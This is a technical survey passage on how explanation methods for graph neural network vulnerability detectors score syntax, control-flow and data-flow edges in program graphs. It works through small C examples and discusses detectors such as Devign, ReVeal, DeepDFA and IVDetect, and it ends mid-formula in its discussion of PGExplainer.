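# Edge-type attributions for code models: do explanations follow syntax, control flow or data flow?

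## Program graphs and the neural networks that read them

Many neural networks that analyse software take a program as a graph. The nodes are pieces of code, such as a variable, a comparison or a whole statement, and the edges are relations between them. Some edges record how the code is nested, others which statement can run after which, and others where a variable gets its value and where the program uses it. When such a network labels a function as insecure, an engineer may want to know which of these relations the label depended on. One way to find out is an edge-type attribution, which scores the edges by their contribution to the label and then adds up the scores by type.

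Most of the research is about finding security vulnerabilities, and much of it uses C code. A very short C function is enough to show what the graphs contain.

```c
void f(char *src, unsigned n, unsigned m) {
    char buf[8];
    if (n < 8)
        memcpy(buf, src, n);
}
```

The function sets aside eight bytes called `buf` and copies `n` bytes into them from `src` if `n` is less than 8. Without the check, a caller could pass 100 for `n`, and `memcpy`, the C library's routine for copying memory, would write far past the end of `buf`, causing a buffer overflow. The parameter `m` is unused. If a programmer typed `m < 8` by mistake, the function would look almost the same but would allow this overflow, because nothing would limit `n`.

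### Syntax, control flow and data flow

An abstract syntax tree (AST) records how statements and expressions nest. The root of the tree for `f` is the function node, which has four children: the three parameters and the body. The body's children are the declaration of `buf` and the `if` statement. The `if` statement's children are the comparison, with children `n` and `8`, and the call to `memcpy`, with children `buf`, `src` and `n`. The tree has 14 nodes and 13 syntax edges, though a real parser would add a few more for types. No edge connects the `n` in the comparison to the `n` in the call, which are separate leaves with the same name.

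A control-flow graph (CFG) keeps only the statements and conditions, and an edge connects each one to any that may run directly after it. In `f`, edges go from the entry to the declaration and from the declaration to the comparison. Two edges leave the comparison, a "true" edge to the call and a "false" edge to the exit. The last edge goes from the call to the exit.

A data-flow graph (DFG) links each place where a variable gets a value to the places where the program uses that value. The parameter `n` therefore has edges to the comparison and the call, and `src` has one to the call. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery* (Ganz, Härterich and colleagues, 2021) also counts a variable's declaration as a starting point, which adds an edge from the declaration of `buf` to the call.

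Data-flow edges depend on the other two kinds. Kadoshnikov, Izurieta and Revelle point out in *A Comparative Study of Program Graph Effectiveness for Binary Vulnerability Detection* that a tool needs both the syntax tree and the possible execution paths to work out where a variable gets its value and where that value ends up. Data-flow edges are also approximate. In *ATLAS*, Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that builds all three graphs for C and C++ and list what its data-flow edges miss: values that travel through pointer arithmetic, pointers stored on the heap, or untyped callbacks. A missing data-flow edge is therefore weak evidence that no data flows.

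### Control dependence

Control dependence differs from control flow. A statement is control-dependent on a condition when the condition's outcome decides whether the statement runs. In `f`, the call to `memcpy` is control-dependent on `n < 8`. The comparison runs in any case, so it is not control-dependent on the declaration before it, even though a control-flow edge joins the two. Similarly, if `f` printed a message after the `if` block, control would flow from `memcpy` to the print statement, but the print statement would not be control-dependent on any condition.

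The program dependence graph (PDG) consists of control-dependence edges and data-dependence edges, which are also called data-flow edges. Yamaguchi, Golde and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling and Discovering Vulnerabilities with Code Property Graphs*, warn that the PDG's control edges "are not simply control flow edges" and that the order of execution cannot be recovered from the graph. Later papers use these terms more loosely. Cao, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *BGNN4VD*, describe the control-flow arrows in one figure as control dependence. Farmer, Ufuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network*, write that control dependency graphs focus on execution order, which the 2014 paper says the PDG loses. Anyone comparing edge-type totals across papers therefore has to check whether "control" means control flow or control dependence.

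### The merged graphs

Yamaguchi and colleagues merged the syntax tree, the control-flow graph and the program dependence graph into one code property graph (CPG). Every statement and condition has a node in all three, and only the tree has further nodes for the smaller parts. The merged graph can therefore keep the nodes of the tree and pool the edges:

$$V = V_{AST}, \qquad E = E_{AST} \cup E_{CFG} \cup E_{PDG}$$

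For `f`, with entry and exit markers added, the pool looks like this.

| Edge type | Edges in `f` | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax (AST) | function to `src`, `n`, `m` and body; body to declaration and `if`; `if` to comparison and call; comparison to `n` and `8`; call to `buf`, `src` and `n` | 13 |
| Control flow (CFG) | entry to declaration; declaration to comparison; comparison to call; comparison to exit; call to exit | 5 |
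| Data flow (DFG or DDG) | `n` to comparison; `n` to call; `src` to call; declaration of `buf` to call | 4 |
| Control dependence (CDG) | comparison to call | 1 |

Two edges run from the comparison to the call, one for control flow and one for control dependence. Joern's documentation, *Code Property Graph*, defines the structure as a multigraph, so several edges may join the same two nodes. Most of these studies use Joern, an open-source tool, to build their graphs. Cao and colleagues use the code composite graph (CCG), which combines syntax, control-flow and data-flow edges but leaves out control dependence. The CCG of `f` would have 22 edges instead of 23.

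The code property graph was originally designed for people to search. One query by Yamaguchi and colleagues looks for calls to `memcpy` whose third argument is a number that comes from a user and isn't used in any comparison along the way. The query needs syntax edges to find the third argument, data-flow edges to trace the number back to its source, and control-flow edges to establish that the check is missing. The same team sorted the 88 vulnerabilities reported for the Linux kernel in 2012 into 12 types and asked which graphs an analyst would need to describe each type. The syntax tree alone was enough for one type, insecure arguments. The full graph could at least partly describe every type except race conditions and design errors.

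This is a good reason to expect a competent detector to use more than syntax. It is still only an expectation, because a trained network, unlike a hand-written query, doesn't specify which edges it uses.

### Message passing

A graph neural network (GNN) first gives each node a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the node's type and text. It then updates each node's vector using the vectors of its neighbours, and repeats this several times. After six rounds, a node's vector can contain information from nodes up to six edges away. Finally, the network combines the node vectors to compute a prediction for the whole graph.

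Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, print the update in an untyped form:

$$x'_v = \mathrm{GRU}\Big(x_v,\; \sum_{(u,v)\in E} g(x_u)\Big)$$

Here $x_v$ is the current vector of node $v$, and the sum runs over every node $u$ with an edge into $v$. The function $g$, which is the same for every edge, turns a neighbour's vector into a message. GRU stands for gated recurrent unit, a small trained component that controls how much of the old vector to keep and how much of the incoming sum to add.

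The typed alternative comes from Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019), in *Devign*. Written out for a single node, their layer is

$$h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{GRU}\Big(h_v^{(t-1)},\; \sum_{p=1}^{k}\; \sum_{(u,v)\in E_p} \big(W_p\, h_u^{(t-1)} + b\big)\Big)$$

where $h_v^{(t)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after round $t$, $k$ is the number of edge types, $E_p$ is the set of edges of type $p$, and $b$ is a constant vector learned in training. Each type has its own weight matrix $W_p$.

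The difference is easy to see at the `memcpy` node of `f`, where six edges arrive. The untyped layer adds up

$$g(\text{if}) + 2\,g(\text{comparison}) + g(n) + g(\text{src}) + g(\text{buf})$$

and the typed layer, leaving $b$ aside, adds up

$$W_{AST}\,h_{\text{if}} + W_{CFG}\,h_{\text{comparison}} + W_{CDG}\,h_{\text{comparison}} + W_{DFG}\,(h_n + h_{\text{src}} + h_{\text{buf}}).$$

Training can shrink $W_{AST}$ and enlarge $W_{DFG}$, which makes the network rely more on data flow. An untyped layer can't make this adjustment because it doesn't receive edge types as input. An untyped network can still infer some edge-type information from the node vectors, since they encode node types and a literal such as `8` has only syntax edges. How much it infers in practice has to be measured.

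Some detectors ignore edge types and others use them. *Vignat* (2023) describes a detector that ignores the differences between relations and deletes duplicate edges. In `f`, this would merge the two edges from the comparison to the call, and an analyst who later wanted to assign the merged edge a type would have to pick one. *Enhancing Code Vulnerability Detection via Vulnerability-Preserving Data Augmentation* (2024) builds an edge-aware network, on the grounds that different edge types in the code property graph carry different meanings. *Spotting Silent Buffer Overflows in Execution Trace* (2021) also builds one, with separate parameters for each edge type. Farmer and colleagues' network can run with no edge information, with a short vector for each of the 20 edge types in the current code property graph format, or with a layer built for typed relations.

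### Three vulnerability detectors

In most of these studies, vulnerability detection means classifying a single function as vulnerable or not. Three detectors appear often in work on explanations.

Zhou and colleagues' model, Devign, takes a function's syntax tree and adds control-flow edges, data-flow edges and edges between consecutive tokens. Six rounds of typed message passing update the node vectors, and a convolutional module turns them into a score for how likely the function is to be vulnerable.

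ReVeal, by Chakraborty and colleagues, runs eight rounds of gated message passing over the code property graph and sums the node vectors. A second network, trained to separate the representations of vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions, uses this sum to classify the function.

BGNN4VD, by Cao and colleagues, adds a reversed copy of every edge to the code composite graph, so that information also travels from the use of a variable back to its source. The model runs eight rounds of message passing, with separate messages for each edge type, and feeds the result to a convolutional classifier that outputs 1 for a vulnerable function and 0 otherwise.

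Devign's data-flow edges differ slightly from those in the table above. The original edges were labelled with variable names, which would have produced far too many edge types, so Zhou and colleagues replaced them with three relations called LastRead, LastWrite and ComputedFrom. ComputedFrom applies to assignments, and `f` has none. LastRead connects the `n` in the call to the `n` in the comparison, although no value moves between them because both only read `n`.

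It is also unclear whether ReVeal distinguishes edge types. The printed formula has no edge types, but the paper calls its network a gated graph neural network, a family that Cao and colleagues describe as having a separate learnable parameter for each type, so the formula may be shorthand.

Ganz and colleagues explained a rebuilt version of Devign, in which they replaced the original's gated layers with six plain graph convolutions that performed slightly better for them. They define such a layer as $y = AXW$, where $A$ records which nodes are neighbours, $X$ holds the node vectors and $W$ is a single weight matrix for all edges. This version therefore does not distinguish edge types, and conclusions about it may not apply to the original, which does.

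### Faithfulness and task alignment

An explainer is a method for explaining a model's predictions. It scores a node, an edge or a path for its contribution to one prediction, and this score is called an attribution. People judge attributions by two standards that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how well the scores describe what the model used, while task alignment is how well the code they highlight matches the code relevant to the bug.

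A detector might flag the faulty version of `f`, which has `m < 8` in place of `n < 8`, only because it contains the word `memcpy`. An explanation that puts all its weight on the `memcpy` node would then be faithful to the model, but a security engineer would learn almost nothing about the bug from it. The engineer would prefer an explanation that highlights the data-flow edge carrying the unchecked `n` into the call, even though the model did not use that edge to reach its decision.

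When Chakraborty and colleagues retrained four published detectors on real-world code, performance fell by about 54 per cent on average from the reported results. Explanation methods indicated that the models relied on features unrelated to the vulnerabilities, such as particular variable and function names. Farmer and colleagues later tested ReVeal, the detector Chakraborty's group proposed as a remedy, on projects absent from the training data. Its F1 score (a combined measure of missed bugs and false alarms, with 100 as the best value) was 8.67, against 18.17 for the newer network from Farmer and colleagues. With scores this low, neither model can be assumed to have learned what makes code vulnerable.

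Ganz and colleagues test faithfulness with descriptive accuracy, which removes the highest-scored nodes and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. They also expect a good explainer to favour what they call semantically meaningful edges over syntax edges, "assuming the model correctly learns to identify security vulnerabilities". The expectation is reasonable only under that assumption, which therefore matters a great deal when interpreting edge-type totals. If the model has learned something else, an explainer that puts most of its weight on syntax edges may still be faithful to the model.

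## What it means for a model to use data flow rather than syntax

Saying that a detector uses data flow can mean three things, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. The weakest claim is that data-flow edges are part of the model's input. A stronger claim is that its predictions change when data flow changes and syntax stays fixed. The strongest is that the network's internal computation tracks which definitions reach which uses, where a definition is any place that gives a variable a value.

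### Data-flow edges in the input

Anyone can check the weakest claim by looking at the graph. In *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs*, Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi (2017) added data-flow edges to the syntax trees of C# programs, using the LastRead, LastWrite and ComputedFrom relations that Devign also uses. They gave their network a task they call variable misuse, in which it picks the variable that belongs in a blanked-out spot in a program. The faulty version of `f` has a bug of this kind, with `m` where `n` belongs. The network chose the right variable 85.5 per cent of the time. It also found a real bug in the open-source project RavenDB, where a test checked one variable twice and never checked the other.

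This success doesn't show that the network used the edges as data flow. Each candidate variable also came with its name and type, which can reveal the answer. Extra edges also shorten the paths that messages travel. In `f`, the parameter `n` is four syntax edges away from the call to `memcpy` but only one data-flow edge away. *Learning Graph Structure With A Finite-State Automaton Layer* (2020) found that, on variable misuse in Python, edges from random walks over the syntax tree helped about as much as edges from hand-engineered program analysis, so better connectivity may matter more than what the edges mean. Retraining a detector without its data-flow edges removes both their meaning and the shorter paths, so it can't separate the two effects.

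### Testing predictions with pairs of programs

Testing the claim about predictions requires pairs of programs that differ in data flow or in syntax, but not in both. A model that uses only data flow would base its prediction on where values come from and where they go, while a model that uses only syntax would base it on the shape of the syntax tree and the types of its nodes.

Changing the check in `f` from `n < 8` to `m < 8` makes the function unsafe. The syntax tree keeps its 14 nodes and 13 edges, and the control-flow graph keeps its five edges. There are still four data-flow edges, but the one into the comparison now comes from `m` instead of `n`. The model that uses data flow should therefore switch its prediction from safe to vulnerable, while the model that uses syntax can't, because nothing it depends on has changed.

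One leaf of the tree now contains a different letter, so a model that reads names might simply react to `m`. Swapping the two names throughout the original function controls for this. The function then checks `m` and copies `m` bytes, which is safe, but its comparison looks exactly as it does in the faulty version. A model that flags only the faulty version must be responding to something other than the letter.

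Loops allow the opposite test.

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    s += a[i];

i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    s += a[i];
    i++;
}
```

The two loops do the same thing, but their trees differ. The `for` node has the initialisation and the increment among its children. In the `while` version, the initialisation comes before the loop and the increment goes into the body. The statements still run in the same order, and every value of `i` reaches the same uses. (A `continue` in the body would spoil the pair, because it would skip the increment in the `while` version only.)

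| Edit | Syntax tree | Data flow | Data-flow user | Syntax user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `n < 8` to `m < 8` | same shape | changes | switches to vulnerable | keeps its prediction |
| Swap `n` and `m` throughout `f` | same shape | same apart from names | keeps its prediction | keeps its prediction |
| `for` to `while` | changes | same | keeps its prediction | may change its prediction |

The loop test is weak on its own because a model that labels everything safe passes it, although *LLMxCPG* (2025) treats stability under such rewrites as a sign that a model captures vulnerability patterns rather than superficial features. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), most models lost accuracy to varying degrees after meaning-preserving rewrites, but the performance of UniXcoder, a transformer pre-trained on code, fell by only 0.1 per cent on average. *Dataflow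 Analysis-Inspired Deep Learning for Efficient Vulnerability Detection* (Steenhoek, Gao and Le, 2024) tested its own trained copy of UniXcoder on 17 buggy programs from unfamiliar projects, and the model labelled all 17 non-vulnerable. A model like that would look very stable on those programs under any rewrite.

Failing a rewrite test isn't conclusive either, because a tool that uses data flow can fail when its model of a library is incomplete. CodeQL is a code analysis tool whose taint tracking, which follows untrusted values through a program, is a data-flow analysis by design. Yet *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (2026) describes ordinary rewrites that make CodeQL miss vulnerabilities, mostly inside library functions for which it already has a summary of how values pass through. Failures are also hard to interpret for AI agents that look for vulnerabilities. In *Natural Code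 Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), their average success rate fell from 32.8 per cent to 26.9 per cent under six standard synthetic rewrites, and to 19.1 per cent under more natural ones. The agents clearly depend on how the code is written, but we can't tell from the drop which aspect of the writing matters.

An edit also cannot change exactly one property of a program, as Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*. If an edit makes "the comparison uses `n`" false, then "the comparison uses `n` and the function calls `memcpy`" becomes false too, as do endlessly many other combinations. They therefore settle for edits that affect as few properties as possible.

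One of their edits, the "def-use break", takes a variable that is assigned twice and gives the second definition and its later uses a random new name. The edit's name is misleading here, because every value still travels from the same definition to the same uses. The edit tests whether a model needs names to follow data flow, not whether it detects a change in data flow.

### Why syntax and data flow overlap

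Tools compute data flow from syntax, although the program pairs present the two as alternatives. Yamaguchi (2015) describes the steps in his doctoral thesis. A tool first translates `if`, `while` and `for` statements in the syntax tree into control-flow edges, then corrects the result for jumps such as `break` and `goto`. Next it lists the variables that each statement defines and uses, and follows the control-flow edges to find which definitions reach which statements.

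The syntax tree, with its names and the order of its statements, therefore already contains almost everything needed to work out the data flow. The main exception is knowledge about library functions. For example, the standard functions `read` and `write` both take a pointer to a buffer, but only `read` changes the buffer's contents. When a function's source code is missing, Yamaguchi's tool infers that the function changes an argument if it appears to do so in more than 10 per cent of the calls to it. Some data-flow edges are therefore guesses, and a model may be right to ignore them.

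A model can also recover data flow from names. Every variable in `f` has a single definition, so linking each use to the definition with the same name produces exactly the right data-flow edges. A transformer that reads plain text could do this by comparing tokens. It would pass both the `n` and `m` test and the renaming control without any data-flow edges in its input.

Name matching breaks down when a variable has more than one definition. In the programs below, `get_len()` returns a number that an attacker controls.

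```c
/* safe */
n = 8;  /* runs second */
```

This assignment protects a later copy of `n` bytes if it comes after `n = get_len();`, because it overwrites the attacker's number. In the opposite order, the attacker's number overwrites the 8:

```c
/* unsafe */
n = 8;
n = get_len();
memcpy(buf, src, n);
```

The two programs contain the same statements and names in a different order. Syntax edges alone don't record the order of a node's children, so Allamanis and colleagues add edges between consecutive tokens. A graph neural network with only syntax edges, and no other record of order, would receive the same graph for both programs and have to give them the same label. To label them differently, a model has to detect that the later assignment overwrites the earlier one.

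### Reaching definitions

Compilers solve this problem with reaching-definitions analysis. A definition reaches a statement if some path through the control-flow graph leads from one to the other without giving the variable a new value on the way. For each statement $v$, the analysis computes the set of definitions that arrive, $IN[v]$, and the set that leave, $OUT[v]$:

$$IN[v] = \bigcup_{u \in pred(v)} OUT[u]$$

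$$OUT[v] = GEN_v \cup (IN[v] \setminus KILL_v)$$

Here $pred(v)$ contains the statements that can run directly before $v$. $GEN_v$ contains the definition that $v$ makes, if any, and $KILL_v$ contains the other definitions of the same variable, which $v$ overwrites. The following program has four statements.

```c
n = get_len();          /* 1 */
if (n > 8)              /* 2 */
    n = 8;              /* 3 */
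memcpy(buf, src, n);    /* 4 */
```

Statement 1 makes definition $d_1$ and kills $d_3$, and statement 3 makes $d_3$ and kills $d_1$. Statements 2 and 4 do not define `n`. The analysis starts with empty sets. In each round, it applies both equations to every statement, using the previous round's sets.

| Round | $OUT[1]$ | $OUT[2]$ | $OUT[3]$ | $OUT[4]$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | empty | empty | empty |
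| 1 | $d_1$ | empty | $d_3$ | empty |
| 2 | $d_1$ | $d_1$ | $d_3$ | $d_3$ |
| 3 | $d_1$ | $d_1$ | $d_3$ | $d_1, d_3$ |

A fourth round changes nothing, so the analysis stops. The call uses `n` and both definitions of `n` reach it, so it gets two data-flow edges, one from statement 1 and one from statement 3.

The result doesn't show whether the program is safe, because the analysis ignores the values that decide which path the program takes. It therefore doesn't account for the fact that the attacker's number reaches the call only when it is 8 or less. The sets alone also don't distinguish the two versions of `f`. The definitions of `n` and `m` reach the comparison in both versions, so the analysis must also check which variable the comparison uses.

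### DeepDFA

Steenhoek and colleagues built their detector, DeepDFA, around the similarity between these equations and message passing:

$$a_v^t = \mathrm{AGGREGATE}(\{h_u^{t-1} \mid u \in pred(v)\})$$

$$h_v^t = \mathrm{UPDATE}(h_v^{t-1}, a_v^t)$$

The vector $h_v^t$ corresponds to $OUT[v]$ after round $t$. AGGREGATE combines the vectors of the preceding statements, as the union combines their sets, and UPDATE can add and remove information, as $GEN$ and $KILL$ do. Both are small networks trained on functions labelled vulnerable or non-vulnerable. The exact analysis runs until the sets stop changing, whereas DeepDFA runs for five rounds, so information about a definition travels along at most five control-flow edges.

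A compiler can represent the sets as rows of bits, with one bit for each definition in the program, but this doesn't work for a network that has to compare programs with different definitions. DeepDFA instead describes each definition by four properties, which are the library function it calls, the variable's data type, and any constants and operators it uses. For `str = malloc(10 * argc)`, these are `malloc`, `char*`, `10` and `*`. The descriptions come from a dictionary of frequent values, which covered 79.38 per cent of the definitions in the test data.

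DeepDFA's graph contains only control-flow edges. If the network tracks definitions, it does so without data-flow edges, and an edge-type total would assign all the attribution to control flow. The strongest claim can therefore be true even when the weakest is false.

On Big-Vul, a dataset of 188,636 C and C++ functions, DeepDFA reached an F1 score of 68.26, against 32.94 for ReVeal and 26.85 for Devign. Among transformers that read the code as text, UniXcoder (95.11) and LineVul (93.23) did much better than DeepDFA, but CodeT5 (45.61) and CodeBERT (21.04) did worse. On DbgBench, a set of real bugs that professional developers had diagnosed, DeepDFA found an average of 8.7 of the 17 bugs over three runs, while UniXcoder and LineVul found none. DeepDFA also correctly identified three of five repaired programs as not vulnerable.

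Steenhoek and colleagues hope that the learned vectors encode reaching definitions, but they report no direct test, such as the probes others have used on code transformers. Their results give reason to doubt it, because DeepDFA still scored 68.04 when data types were the only description of each definition. In that version, `n = 8` and `n = get_len()` have identical descriptions, so the network can't distinguish which of them reaches the copy. DeepDFA can therefore achieve nearly all of its performance on Big-Vul without that ability.

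The full version's descriptions leave out variable names, so the network can't determine whether a second assignment to an `unsigned` variable overwrites the first or sets a different variable. The two versions of `f` would also have identical representations, because `n` and `m` have the same type, so DeepDFA would have to give both the same label even though its design imitates data-flow analysis. Steenhoek and colleagues suggest that DeepDFA performs well on new projects because it doesn't rely on misleading names. That is plausible, but it would be true whether or not the network tracks definitions.

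### How much syntax should matter

Ganz and colleagues write that syntax edges "should not encode much information when identifying vulnerable code". They cite Yamaguchi and colleagues' survey of Linux kernel bugs, which sorted 88 vulnerabilities by the graphs an analyst needs to describe them.

| Graphs needed | Vulnerability types, with number of cases |
|---|---|
| Syntax tree alone | insecure arguments (1) |
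| Syntax tree and program dependence graph | missing permission checks (6), division by zero (3), some buffer overflows |
| Syntax tree and control-flow graph | resource leaks (10), some uses of memory after its release (3 cases in all) |
| All three | memory disclosure (21), buffer overflows in general (16), null pointers (8), integer overflows (3), integer type errors (1) |
| Not describable | design errors (10), race conditions (6) |

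Syntax alone accounts for one case out of 88, which is good evidence that it is rarely enough. But every combination that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested includes the syntax tree, so the survey can't show that syntax is unnecessary.

The survey also concerns what it takes to describe a bug properly, whereas a trained detector only has to predict a label. A clue can be very useful for prediction without fully describing the bug. C's old `gets` function reads a line into a buffer with no way to limit its length, so the call alone is a strong warning. Yamaguchi and colleagues give similar examples, such as a call to `sprintf` whose format string is not a constant, or arithmetic inside the argument of a memory allocation. They warn that syntax-only searches often raise many false alarms, but five of the 18 new kernel vulnerabilities they found came from a syntax-only query.

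Ganz and colleagues note that if a function contains no critical calls, a model does not need data flow or control flow. The name of a call is in a node, not in a syntax edge, so a model could use this clue without using any edges.

In some bugs, the error itself is syntactic. Ganz and colleagues reprint the repair of CVE-2020-8597, a buffer overflow in a program that manages point-to-point network connections. The repair changed one condition:

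```c
if (vallen >= len + sizeof (rhostname))        /* before */
if (len - vallen >= (int) sizeof (rhostname))  /* after */
```

The condition is supposed to catch host names that are too long for the buffer `rhostname`. An earlier line already rejects any input where `vallen` is greater than `len`, so the old condition could never be true. Both versions have the same control flow and use the same variables, with the same definitions reaching them. Only the expression inside the condition differs, and a graph whose data-flow edges join whole statements records that difference only in the syntax tree. An explainer that gave its highest scores to the syntax edges inside this condition would be marking the code that the developers had to fix.

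## How explanation methods score the edges of a program graph

Some explainers score edges directly, so they can mark, for example, the syntax edges inside a faulty condition. Others score nodes or whole paths through the graph, and an analyst then has to derive edge scores from those. Even a method that scores edges may ignore their types, which matters if the analyst plans to add up the scores by type.

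### Two edges between the same nodes

In the function `f`, a control-flow edge and a control-dependence edge both run from the comparison `n < 8` to the call to `memcpy`, so they differ only in type. A method that must give both edges the same score doesn't use edge types, so any difference it shows between types elsewhere must come from the nodes that the edges connect.

Parallel edges are common in program graphs. A control-flow edge and a data-flow edge both join two consecutive statements when the second uses a value set by the first, as in `n = get_len();` followed by `memcpy(buf, src, n);`.

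The result of the test depends partly on the network. Many explainers multiply each message by a mask value between 0, which blocks the message, and 1, which leaves it unchanged. Let $m_1$ be the mask value of the control-flow edge into the call and $m_2$ that of the control-dependence edge. In an untyped layer, the comparison contributes

$$(m_1 + m_2)\,g(\text{comparison})$$

to the call's new vector, and in a typed layer it contributes

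$$(m_1 W_{CFG} + m_2 W_{CDG})\,h_{\text{comparison}}.$$

The untyped network's prediction depends only on the sum of the two mask values. Values of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5 all produce the same prediction, so the model provides no basis for ranking one edge above the other. In the typed network, changing $m_1$ generally has a different effect from changing $m_2$, because the two matrices differ.

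### GNNExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for a small part of the graph that is enough to produce the model's prediction by itself. The method takes a trained network, one input graph and the network's prediction for it. Leaving node features aside, it searches for the subgraph $G_S$ that maximises the mutual information

$$MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

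where $Y$ is the predicted label and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The network is already trained, so $H(Y)$ is constant. Maximising the mutual information therefore means finding the subgraph that leaves the network least uncertain about the label.

Trying every subgraph is impossible for realistic code. The 23 edges of `f` already allow more than eight million subgraphs, and the graphs that Ganz and colleagues built for ReVeal have a median of 1,132 edges. GNNExplainer therefore gives each edge an adjustable number $M_e$, which the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns into a mask value between 0 and 1. It then adjusts all the numbers together by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains neural networks, while the model itself stays fixed. With the two main penalties, the loss is roughly

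$$-\log P(\hat{y} \mid A \odot \sigma(M), X) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_e \sigma(M_e) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_e H(\sigma(M_e))$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the label to explain, $A$ is the matrix that records the edges, $X$ holds the node features, and $\odot$ multiplies each edge by its mask value. The first term is small when the model still predicts the original label from the masked graph.

The second term penalises size. Ying and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 0.005, so fully removing one edge reduces the penalty by 0.005. Ignoring the entropy penalty, removing an edge lowers the total loss whenever it reduces the label's probability by less than about half a per cent of its value. The third term is the entropy of each mask value. It pushes the values away from 0.5, where entropy is highest, and towards 0 or 1, where it is zero.

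After 100 to 300 rounds of adjustment, the method discards edges with low mask values. For whole-graph classification, it then keeps only the largest connected piece of what remains. This last step can remove an isolated data-flow edge even if its score is high, so an analyst who wants totals by edge type should use the mask values from before it.

The mathematical justification for replacing subgraphs with a continuous mask assumes that the loss is convex, meaning that every local minimum is also a global minimum. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks violate this assumption but report that the optimisation still often finds good explanations.

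An edge can get a low score even if the model used it. If a control-flow edge and a data-flow edge carry the same information, keeping either one may be enough to preserve the prediction, and the size penalty favors dropping the other.

GNNExplainer can distinguish parallel edges of different types. For graphs with typed edges, a footnote in the paper describes a separate mask matrix for each type, so the two edges from the comparison to the call have separate mask values. In a typed network, these values affect the prediction differently, so optimisation can set them differently. The paper's experiments, on synthetic graphs, molecules and Reddit discussions, don't compare edge types.

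In an untyped network, separate masks can produce a meaningless difference between two edges' scores. Suppose the two mask values start at random at 0.6 and 0.4. The prediction term and the size penalty depend only on their sum, but the entropy penalty pushes 0.6 towards 1 and 0.4 towards 0, so one edge can end up with a high score and the other with a low one purely because of the starting values. Repeating the run from many random starts would reveal this, because each edge would score higher about half the time.

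### Soft masks and node attributes

In a real program, one statement either can or can't run directly after another, so a mask value of 0.4 has no counterpart there. The network's training also included no edges weakened in this way. He, Ji and Huang (2023) therefore warn in *Illuminati* of "introduced evidence", noise that the mask adds to the input. Their explainer also learns edge masks, but it draws values from a range slightly wider than 0 to 1, then clips them to between 0 and 1, so many are exactly 0 or 1 during optimisation.

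Illuminati also learns a mask for every attribute of every node, such as whether a statement contains the keyword `free`. He and colleagues tested it on a Devign model whose graphs had statements as nodes and control flow or data flow as edges. In one comparison, they kept only the six highest-scoring nodes of each function and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. For functions from a dataset on null-pointer errors, it did in 95.5 per cent of cases when they scored nodes by attribute masks alone, and in 80.2 per cent when they used edge masks alone. For use-after-free errors, the figures were 81.4 and 74.9 per cent, and for double frees they were almost equal. Node attributes evidently mattered a great deal to this model, and adding up edge scores cannot show their effect.

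Illuminati assigns edge masks to pairs of nodes, as GNNExplainer does without the typed extension. As published, it therefore does not give separate scores to a control-flow edge and a data-flow edge between the same two statements.

### IVDetect

*Vulnerability Detection with Fine-Grained Interpretations* (Li, Wang and Nguyen, 2021) presents IVDetect, a vulnerability detector that combines a graph neural network with GNNExplainer. IVDetect represents each function as a program dependence graph. When it flags a function, GNNExplainer learns a mask over the graph's edges, and the statements in the resulting subgraph form the explanation for the developer.

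One of their examples is CVE-2016-6156, a bug in a Linux driver for Chrome OS devices. The driver copies a message from user memory twice. It uses the size fields from the first copy to reserve a buffer, but another thread can change those fields before the second copy. IVDetect's subgraph contains the second copy and the two later statements that Li and colleagues identify as vulnerable. It omits the first copy, so a developer looking only at the subgraph can't see that the driver reads the data twice.

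IVDetect's explanations cannot include syntax edges, because its graph has none. The detector still uses syntax, since it turns each statement's part of the syntax tree into a vector and combines this with vectors for names, variable types and neighbouring statements. Adding up its attributions by edge type would therefore give syntax a total of zero, however much the model relied on it.

Before the graph layers run, each statement's vector already includes information from the statements it depends on. Unless the explanation method rebuilds these vectors for every mask, blocking an edge leaves some of that information in place, and the edge will look less important than it is.

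IVDetect also fails the test of parallel edges. A dependence graph has its own version of the problem:

```c
while ((c = getchar()) != EOF)
    buf[i++] = c;
```

The loop condition assigns `c` and decides whether the body runs, so a data-dependence edge and a control-dependence edge both lead from the condition to the body. The loop can overflow `buf` because nothing limits `i`. An engineer warned about the overflow might want to know which dependence triggered the warning. Li and colleagues run their graph convolution on a single matrix of connections, in which the two edges share one entry.

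The interpretations also depend on the repairs as well as the detector, because Li and colleagues used the statements changed in each repair as labels when they trained the interpretation model. GNNExplainer does not need such labels. Using them may help the output match the bug, but it makes the output a less direct record of what the detector used. Their main result, that a list of five statements pointed to relevant code in 67 per cent of cases, is therefore about task alignment.

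### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer has to run a new optimisation for every function. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, instead train one small neural network to score the edges of any graph. For graph classification, their method, PGExplainer, computes the score of an edge from node $i$ to node $j$ as

$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}_\Psi([z_i; z_j])$$

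Here, $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the two nodes' final vectors in the model under study, and the brackets join them end to end. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network whose weights, $\Psi$, are the same for all edges in all graphs.

To train these weights, PGExplainer treats each edge as a biased coin that decides whether the edge stays in the graph. A score of 0 means an even chance, and a score of 1 means a chance of about 73 per cent. Hard yes-or-no decisions would block gradient descent, so the method draws a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 and computes a soft decision:

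$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

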